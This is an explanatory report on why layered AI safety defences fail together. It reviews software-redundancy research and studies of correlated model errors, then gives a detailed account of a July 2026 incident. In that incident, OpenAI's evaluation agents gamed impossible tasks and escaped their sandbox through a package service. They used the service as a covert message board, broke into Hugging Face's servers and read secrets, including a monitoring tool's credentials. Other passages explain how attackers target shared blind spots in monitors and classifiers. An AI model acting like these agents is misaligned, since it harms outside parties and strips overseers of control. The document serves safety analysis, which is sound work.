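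Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed on about 126 inputs. Instead, more than one failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight failed together on two of these. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

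Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but comparing cosines sometimes gives the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them might be zero but forgot that it might be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the second fail. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so bad habits picked up at a single university don't explain them.

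The extra programs were still worth having. Knight and Leveson later reported an average failure rate of 0.07% for single programs and 0.004% for groups of three that voted. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for the groups would have been about 0.0001%. Redundancy therefore reduced failures by a factor of nearly 20 on average, while the usual calculation predicted a factor of several hundred. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

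Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. They complained that Knight and Leveson had not required a development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was a small class assignment. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. The critics pointed to their own study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

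Knight and Leveson answer these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, which only checked whether each program was fit for the experiment. The UCLA programs were also small by industrial standards. Above all, counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had since tested 20 programs for independence, using a development method close to the critics' own, and had rejected it again.

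The reply argues convincingly that independence can't be taken for granted. It can't settle how strongly failures coincide in large systems written by professionals, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other programs. Some disagreement persisted. Michael Lyu, another of the critics, later co-wrote *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* with Cai and Vouk, which still calls the correlation of faults "a debatable topic". The question has become practical again because language models can write extra versions cheaply, and people have begun experimenting with this, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

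### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together even if the programmers worked in isolation. They imagine the population of all programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that would fail on it, which measures the input's difficulty.

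If a company draws two programs at random from this population, both fail on a given input x with probability θ(x)². Their failures on that particular input are independent. But the company does not know which input will come next, so it has to average over all of them:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. Independence would give only the first term, (E[θ])², which is too low by the amount of the variance. The variance is zero only if every input that comes up is equally difficult, which is true of few real tasks.

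Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is chosen at random and applies to both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The coins don't affect each other, and the difference arises only because they share the condition. The gap is much larger when some events are hard and others easy. If the two 5% layers described earlier were independent, they would both miss the same event 0.25% of the time. The variance in miss probability across events adds 2.34 percentage points, raising the total to 2.59%.

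Layers that rarely fail can still lose much of their combined protection by failing together. Eckhardt and Lee consider a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, with almost 99% of inputs causing no failures. Using five versions that vote reduces the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, while independent failures would reduce it by more than five orders of magnitude. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

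The model was written for programs that all do the same job, whereas safety layers often do different ones. Littlewood shows in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that the reasoning extends to redundant systems in general, provided that their chance of failure varies with operating conditions. The difference in jobs still matters, because conditions that are difficult for a classifier may not be difficult for a sandbox.

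Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow for this by giving each development method its own measure of difficulty. If the two measures are θA and θB, then:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Cov, the covariance, is positive if the same events tend to be difficult for both layers, and negative if events that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose two layers each miss 80% of a hard 4% of events and 1.875% of the rest, but no event is hard for both. Each layer misses 5% of events overall, but both miss the same event only 0.15% of the time, compared with 0.25% for independent layers. If the same events are hard for both, the joint miss rate is 2.59%. Choosing a second layer that catches what the first misses can therefore reduce the joint miss rate 17-fold, even if that layer is no better on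 average.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming that failures are negatively correlated in a real application, even though this is possible in theory. They also warn against choosing a method only because it is different. If the second method is bad enough, two very different versions can fail together more often than two versions made by the better method.

### How many tests it takes

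Anyone relying on a low joint miss rate therefore needs test evidence for it, and a simple rule gives how many tests that takes. If a layer misses a share p of dangerous events, the chance that it catches all of n test events is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. A layer that passes n tests without a miss therefore has a miss rate of at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

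Showing that one layer's miss rate is at most 1% takes about 300 tests without a miss, or about 475 if there is one miss. Showing that the whole set of layers fails at most once in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. Higher confidence takes more tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, and ten times as many for one in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, but that system's task was fairly stable. Any change to a layer may introduce a new fault, so the cautious practice is to restart the count after each change, and AI developers change their models and classifiers often.

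Testing the three layers separately can replace the 3 million tests only if the layers fail independently. Establishing a miss rate of 1% for each layer takes only 900 tests in total, and the joint miss rate is then 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in a million, if the layers are independent. Without that assumption, the same tests show only that the joint miss rate is at most 1%, which is 10,000 times higher.

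The layers' failures would also have to be almost perfectly independent. In the beta-factor model, if one in 10,000 of each layer's failures came from a shared cause, that cause would add one in a million to the joint miss rate, doubling it. No test of 300 events could detect so small an overlap.

A company could instead measure the factors in the chain rule directly. To show that the second layer misses at most 1% of what gets past the first, it would need about 300 events that the first layer had missed. If the first layer misses 1%, collecting them takes about 30,000 dangerous events. Testing the third layer the same way would need 300 events that had got past both of the others, which takes about 3 million dangerous events if the second layer also misses 1% of what reaches it. Measuring the factors separately therefore still requires a very large test. Red teams can produce misses much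 faster by searching for them, but the sample then contains only the misses they knew how to find.

Targets for life-critical software are often far stricter than one in a million. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for such software, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to treat it as an axiom. Anyone who multiplies the miss rates should therefore have to show that the layers fail independently. A more modest claim is much easier to support. If a company spends its 900 tests on all three layers working together and nothing gets through, it can claim a joint miss rate of at most 0.33% without assuming independence. Separate tests would support a limit of only 1%, although they would reveal more about how much protection each layer provides.

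### When someone looks for the hard events

All of these figures depend on the mix of events the system encounters, which an adversary deliberately changes. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a program's reliability means its reliability in a particular environment, and that tests predict it only if the test cases resemble those that will occur in use.

In the example with hard events, the three layers jointly miss 2.05% of dangerous events because only 4% are hard. An attacker who can recognise the hard ones will send only those. Each layer then misses 80%, and 51% of the attacks get past all three. That is 25 times the average joint miss rate and about 4,100 times the rate for independent layers. After five such attempts, the attacker has a 97% chance of at least one success, although no layer has become less effective. An AI agent in training might find the same events without malice,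 because it makes many attempts and training reinforces whatever earns a reward.

A certificate can be correct and still offer no protection against a failure that all the layers share. Suppose one dangerous event in 1,000 is of a kind that all three layers always miss, and that they catch everything else. Each layer's miss rate is 0.1%, well within a limit of 1%. A test of 300 events drawn from the ordinary mix has a 74% chance of including none of that kind, in which case the layer passes without a miss. All three layers could easily be correctly certified, yet an attacker who discovered that kind of event would get through every time.

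More tests from the same mix would give a better estimate of the 0.1%, but that rate doesn't measure protection against an attacker, who chooses which requests to send. Reporting a miss rate for each kind of event is more useful, because a layer that misses 5% of events on average may still miss 80% of requests in some rare language. The certifier can then check whether the layers share their worst categories. This works only for categories that somebody has thought to test, and an attacker has good reason to look for others. For untested categories, the certifier can learn more from how long skilled attackers took to find a way through all the layers, and what access they had.

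## Why AI safety layers share causes of failure

Two safety layers may miss the same event because it is hard to catch, or because they share something, such as a model, a server or an assumption about what attackers do. A developer can often remove a shared cause once they have found it.

### Seven training methods, seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (preprint October 2025, conference proceedings July 2026) looked for weaknesses shared by seven techniques within a single layer, alignment training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that human raters prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings from another model, which follows written rules. In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model learns from the imperfect labels of a less capable supervisor. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation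 engineering finds the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty and changes it. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker models can do, and a stronger model learns from the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

For each technique, they ask whether it has a real chance of failing under seven conditions:

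- safety tax: developers will not or cannot bear the technique's cost, including any loss of performance;
- capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps;
- deception: models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- collusion: models cooperate to defeat the technique;
- emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely;
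- evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- generalisation: the model carries its alignment training over to new situations in dangerous ways.

In the table, "yes" means the technique is prone to failure under that condition. An asterisk marks an answer that Dung and Mai contradict elsewhere in the paper.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
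|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no* | no | yes | no | no | no | yes* |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear* | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no* | no* | no | no | yes |

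RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five failure conditions, and RLAIF and weak-to-strong training also share a sixth, collusion. Each method takes a model that has already learned most of its abilities and adjusts it using judgements of its outputs. This largely explains why the three are the easiest of the seven to add to today's models and why they are vulnerable together. If the model is faking good behaviour, or the judge can't tell good work from bad, all three train the model on misleading evidence.

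A developer that used all three would therefore have five conditions under which all of them might fail. According to the table, adding representation engineering would reduce these to two, deception and generalisation, and adding debate as well would leave only generalisation. These counts do not measure risk, since a "yes" may stand for a likely failure or a remote one. They also assume that the techniques can be combined, and Dung and Mai know of no leading model that uses debate.

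They filled in each cell by argument, and some arguments are stronger than others. They judge RLHF prone to emergent misalignment because experimenters have produced it in models trained with RLHF. They reason by analogy for RLAIF, because it is not publicly known whether OpenAI used it on the models in that experiment. They expect debate to fail once models are capable enough, because gorillas could not judge a debate between humans.

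The contradictions in Dung and Mai's paper matter most for iterated amplification. Their table does not list deception or collusion as failure conditions for it, but in the text they write that systems trained this way may be prone to both. Counting these would raise its failure conditions from two to four and weaken their claim that it has among the fewest. They also mark the effect of capability on Scientist AI as unclear in the table but count it as a failure mode in the text. For representation engineering, they omit the generalisation problem from their closing discussion and rate the safety tax as moderate there, having earlier rated it low. None of this affects RLHF, RLAIF or weak-to-strong training, so the main finding still holds.

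Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it is entirely theoretical. It covers only training and design methods, not monitoring or other controls around the model. A developer that combined all seven techniques would strengthen its alignment training but would not add a second safety layer.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Many of the other layers also depend on language models, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, compared with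 13% if wrong answers were random. On the Stanford questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if wrong answers were random.

Random answers are a weak baseline, because unrelated models could choose the same wrong answer if it looks plausible. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions, and between models with the same architecture, by 7.6 points. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for shared company and architecture. A developer would have gained almost no variety by pairing one Google model with a model from another company, Writer. The two gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

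Two accurate models often agree because both are right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how far agreement exceeds what independent models of the same accuracy would show. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. The models' mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

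Models also grade similar models generously. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. A large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). The bias extended to similar models from other families and remained after they controlled for accuracy. They caution that this is a correlation and that they could measure similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

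Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of models acting as judges, which is closer to what a monitor does. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which by a standard formula for overlapping votes makes the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. Kohli attributes only 7% to 14% of the panel's lost accuracy to shared difficulty on this dataset. However, the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

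Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

These averages still do not give a joint miss rate. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Chen proved that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often every model in a group is wrong. Measuring the joint miss rate requires counting the cases that get past all the models.

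### Model judges and fixed rules

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, made such a count for the checks that approve or block an agent's actions. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, such as commands that would delete a database. Four language models and a set of 174 fixed rules judged each action. The rules look for dangerous patterns in the text of a command and don't use a model.

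One judge missed 59 of the 560 actions. A second judge also missed 59, and 29 of those were the same actions. Together they missed 5.2% of all actions, compared with the 1.1% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. The rules missed only seven of the first judge's 59, so that pair missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%. The rules alone missed more actions than the second judge did, but they caught many more of the first judge's misses.

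A layer's own score can therefore be a poor measure of how much it adds to the other layers. When Yang tested an extra pack of rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But for any group of three judges, the new rules caught none of the cases that all three had missed.

The favourable result for rules needs some caution because their developers had tuned them on one part of the test data and patched them after seeing another. The rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions in the remaining part, which covered cloud systems they did not target. Yang did not include an attacker who adapts to the checks, and found the sample too small to establish that rules and judges fail independently.

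The 5.2% and 1.3% figures also depend on counting an action as caught when it is referred to a person. One judge referred 47 actions, so its miss rate was 1.4% if somebody handled every referral and 9.8% if nobody did. With the overloaded reviewers described earlier, the rate would have been close to 9.8%.

### What the layers have in common

The most obvious shared cause is a common base model, which Bensalem and colleagues warned about. For example, a developer might save money by adapting a model into the classifier that guards it. In the data Kim and colleagues used, two Llama models probably built on the same base gave the same answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong. It is harder to prove that a common base makes safeguards fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that seven safeguards around one model did not fail independently, but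 differences in difficulty explained 71% of the association among most pairs, so the model itself may not be the cause.

Different models may write similarly flawed code because they share training data. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. A reviewing model trained on the same code may treat those errors as normal. Anyone who plants harmful examples in public data might also affect both the model that writes the code and the one that reviews it. Shared data probably doesn't explain everything, and Hossain and colleagues could not identify why leading models share so many errors. They tested one possible cause by giving three smaller models further training on preferences, but this slightly reduced the correlation between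 the models' errors.

Using one model family as both worker and monitor adds a bias in the worker's favour. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that monitors judge the same action more favourably when it appears to be their own, especially when the code is incorrect or the action is harmful. The size of such biases varies by model. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a study of complaint handling, all four judges favoured their own family, but GPT-5's bias was much smaller than the others'. A model deliberately working against its developer might also cooperate more easily with a copy of itself.

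Ghanem proposes a test for a pair of this kind. Measure the rate at which the monitor misses flaws that the worker produced, then divide it by the rate at which it misses flaws that someone else planted. If the monitor misses 30% of the worker's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is three, and the monitor is a poor choice for that worker even if it performs well in general.

Layers can share infrastructure even if they use unrelated models. If a classifier, a monitor and a stop switch all accept the same administrator's password, someone who steals it can disable all three. A shared service in OpenAI's sandbox was involved in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Tests like Yang's would not reveal such a weakness, because they examine each layer's judgements while the underlying servers are working normally.

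Shared threat assumptions are probably the hardest cause to detect. Suppose a company's policy on dangerous behaviour doesn't mention that an agent might persuade an employee to run a command for it. The alignment team doesn't train against this, the classifier team doesn't label it, and the monitor treats the conversation as ordinary office talk. If the testers also work from the policy, they won't count the event as a miss, and every layer can get an excellent score. More generally, Ghanem notes that checks made against a specification can't catch mistakes in the specification itself.

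### What would separate the layers

People tend to suggest using a different developer's model first. This should help against a monitor's leniency towards its own family, and against a flaw that one company introduced in training. It does much less against errors in general. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three of Google's. Yang found no clear advantage from a judge made by another vendor. The developer would also have to show confidential transcripts to another company, perhaps a competitor, and might lose control over which model reads them. In 50 of 112 batches, for example, Yang received an older version of Claude Opus than the one requested.

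A less capable model may be a better choice than another leading one. In the same study by Hossain and colleagues, errors by leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with errors by small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. A majority vote of the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was still more accurate than a majority vote of this mixed panel (93.3% against 91.5%), because weaker judges can outvote better ones. That problem disappears if any layer can block an action on its own, though false alarms then add up. More seriously, a small model may not understand what a very capable agent is doing. A purpose-built model may not be different enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models designed for grading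 made errors in the same places as general language models.

Controls that involve no learning, such as fixed rules, permission limits and blocked network connections, offer a more dependable separation between safety layers. A network block does not need to recognise an attack, so a clever explanation that fools a model will not affect it. Ghanem argues that such tools can restore independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. Yang's unfamiliar test, with 46 misses out of 87, showed why that limit matters. Fixed controls can also be too restrictive, since a permanently sandboxed model is of little use.

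Separate infrastructure means giving the monitor its own servers, credentials and logs, so that a break-in on the agent's side does not reach them. The company must pay for and maintain two systems, and incident responders must work across both. Complete separation is impossible because the monitor has to receive information about the agent. A link that carries data only towards the monitor reduces the danger, but an attacker may still send misleading data through it. The two systems may also run the same operating system and share its flaws.

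Separate teams are useful mainly because they may think of different threats and are less likely to repeat one person's configuration mistake. But separation alone guarantees little. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers who worked separately still produced programs with many common failures, and Ghanem reports that two studies in 2026 found the same when they repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Two teams with different managers and budgets can meet the usual standards for independent checking and still use the same model. Keeping teams apart also makes it harder for each to learn what the other assumes. They should exchange their assumptions and guarantees, but develop their tests and lists of threats separately before comparing them.

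If a developer can make only one change, a fixed control on the most damaging actions looks like the best choice, because it usually takes few resources and does not rely on the monitor being as capable as the agent.

### Why partly overlapping layers still help

Correlated layers are still better than a single layer. Yang's second judge caught 30 of the 59 dangerous actions that the first had missed, roughly halving the number missed. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that layered safeguards are valuable but have significant weaknesses as a whole. A company that already has two similar judges shouldn't remove one just because their errors overlap.

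Adding a second judge can leave the company less safe if it overestimates the added protection and gives its agents more work as a result. Suppose its agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions a month and a single judge misses 105 of them. The company adds Yang's second judge, multiplies the two miss rates and expects only about 11 misses. It then lets the agents do five times as much work, believing that misses will still fall to about 55 a month. Misses instead rise to about 259, even though the second judge works exactly as it did in the test.

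Overlap also affects which layer a company should buy next. Yang compared adding a fourth judge to a panel of three with adding the fixed rules instead, for each of the four possible panels, and counted referrals to a person as misses. In total, the fourth judge caught 22 dangerous actions that the panels had missed, while the fixed rules caught 86. A company can run the same comparison by collecting the events that its current layers miss and testing each candidate layer on them.

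## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident, assumption by assumption

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems without being told to. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular security flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Many agents looked for ways to cheat and left OpenAI's sandbox while doing so. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

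Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety research organisations, carried out a separate review of the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

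All seven usual layers, from alignment training to the people on call, were missing, weakened or ineffective. OpenAI has stated some of the assumptions in this table, and the others are inferences from what it did.

| Layer | State during the evaluation | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Training had rewarded some cheating | Agents would keep to their task even if it was impossible |
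| System prompt | Short and generic | The sandbox would hold |
| Classifiers | Off | The sandbox would hold |
| Access limits | Many jobs shared one credential for a package service | Agents would use the service only to install software |
| Sandbox | No direct internet access, but a link to the package service | The service would not pass on other traffic |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Not running on these evaluations | The riskiest work was elsewhere |
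| People on call | Received alerts on 27 June and 5 July | The activity was under control |

### Safeguards that OpenAI left off

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the classifiers, system prompts and Auto-Review checks it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

Switching off one layer because another is in place is one of the five ways, described earlier, a failure can spread. OpenAI describes this reliance in its technical report, explaining that research work often lacks production safeguards and so needs strong isolation. In its first account of the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated".

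The decision was reasonable, but it made any hole in the sandbox much more dangerous. OpenAI could still have run a monitor on ExploitGym. A monitor can read an agent's work without blocking it, so it wouldn't have lowered any agent's score unless someone chose to stop a run.

### The package service inside the sandbox

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Many tasks require extra software, so OpenAI let the agents reach Artifactory, a service that stores software packages and fetches new ones from the internet. OpenAI hosted the service itself, partly as a precaution, so that the sandboxes would not have to contact public sites directly. However, this connected the sandboxes, which had no internet connection of their own, to a service that did.

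The sandbox could keep agents off the internet only if the package service fetched packages and nothing else. This assumption failed when agents found flaws in the service that let them send other requests through it. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package service instead.

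OpenAI also intended most agents to work in isolation from one another. At first, the agents could get around this without exploiting a security flaw, because their shared credential let them leave files that other agents could read. Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. If so, the sandbox relied on a separation between users that Artifactory did not guarantee.

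OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, states that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The company may well have done so, but the agents found flaws that the tests missed.

### What the agents had learned in training

Holes in the training environments may have weakened alignment before the evaluation began. OpenAI trained the internal model in May and June, when agents could already use the package service to exchange messages and reach the internet. Some training tasks were impossible without a missing file or a blocked website. An agent that got around the restriction could earn a reward, which would reinforce the behaviour.

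In one task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as training went on. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the model's later behaviour. That caution seems right, since nobody has retrained the model without those rewards to compare.

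The agents then faced many more impossible tasks in ExploitGym. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. Some agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was wrong and refused to take part. However, Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that were active on the message board before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined it.

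### Monitoring pointed at other work

OpenAI's accounts of what it had been monitoring differ slightly. On 18 August, it wrote that it had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs. Its technical report eight days later described a focus on internal coding and not research workloads, while the summary published the same day again mentioned many training runs. All three accounts are consistent with the most important fact here, that no chain-of-thought monitor covered the ExploitGym runs.

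OpenAI had judged internal deployments and frontier training runs the most dangerous because they could combine advanced models with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A sandboxed evaluation would be less dangerous by that standard only if the sandbox worked. OpenAI has not said that it reasoned this way. If it did, it relied on the same assumption about the sandbox to justify both turning off the classifiers and using the monitors elsewhere.

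### From the first sighting to the alert

People had several chances to intervene before the attack. On 12 May an agent in training left a note in the package service asking others to upload a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May agents had also used it to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team saw disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board. The Stack reports that the team took no decisive action. The attack began more than six weeks later.

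On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason. The staff may have believed that the sandbox still contained the agents, or that hacking was normal in a test of hacking. The second would be a general problem for such tests, because alerts are easier to dismiss when everyone expects suspicious behaviour.

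The agents then used the package service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the service. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had found it eight days earlier. They treated the problem as a compromised server, when agents were also working together to get out. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

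The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it again just under two days later. They had a new message board by that afternoon. They first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, and the intrusion continued until 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing its source and reported it to law enforcement, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news account. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

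On 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual use of credentials by agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack. As far as OpenAI has reported, none of its tools raised an alert about that attack itself.

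Responders began stopping the runs more than five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. During that time, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from a central store. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, which was part of the system meant to catch anyone who broke into the store.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have". The second wording fits the record better, since staff had seen both the messaging and the internet access before July.

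### What OpenAI says would have worked

OpenAI has made several claims about how other safeguards would have performed, the most important of which is about monitoring. It says that the monitoring system it was using in late August, had it been running in July, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

The paging claim is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly in their written reasoning. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident. For its retrospective review, the company deliberately made its monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. OpenAI had also revised the monitor in the paging claim since the incident, but it is unclear whether that monitor had the same improvements. Even without any tuning, the claim would rest on one incident. A monitor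 that catches the only event it is tested on could still have a miss rate as high as 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate with the claim. ExploitGym involved tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, a monitor that wrongly flagged one run in 1,000 would page staff unnecessarily 30 times, and they might begin to ignore the alerts. A page also doesn't stop an agent by itself. On 27 June, staff received an alert, correctly identified what the agents were doing and let them continue.

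After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall to less than 1% of its baseline when the model ran with a production system prompt and harness (the software that runs a model and carries out its commands). OpenAI attributes this result to the Codex harness in one passage of the technical report, but to the ChatGPT harness in another passage and in the summary.

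"Less than 1% of baseline" is a relative figure, so even a hundredfold reduction, though very valuable, could leave some agents joining an attack. About 700 agents joined this one. If each had been a hundred times less likely to join, about seven might still have joined, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others used. The number could also have been zero, because agents often joined after seeing others take part. OpenAI would need to run many agents together in the production setup to find out.

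OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, Auto-Review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. In normal use, Auto-Review either blocks a risky action or asks the user about it. An unattended evaluation has no user to ask, so the benefit would depend on how many actions Auto-Review blocked outright.

The claim about classifiers is the least informative. OpenAI found that its production classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym answers as unsafe, which is unsurprising because every ExploitGym task involves attacking something. A classifier that flags both the assigned attack and the attack on Hugging Face would have protected Hugging Face by making the evaluation impossible.

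OpenAI's claims also became stronger. In August it claimed that production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company believed, based on retrospective testing, that they "would have prevented" it. This may be true, but largely because the safeguards would have blocked the test itself, so it offers little reassurance about the next evaluation that has to run without them.

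All of these results are weaker evidence than a prospective test would provide, in which OpenAI would fix the safeguard and the pass mark first and then test agents that the safeguard's builders had not studied. Replaying old transcripts also assumes that the agents would have behaved the same way with the safeguard running, which is doubtful because these agents changed their methods whenever something blocked them.

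### What METR and Redwood Research could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted free use of its models. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, mainly about which models were involved, what the agents did and why. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out. They thought cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not test this. Their review therefore doesn't confirm any of OpenAI's claims about what would have worked.

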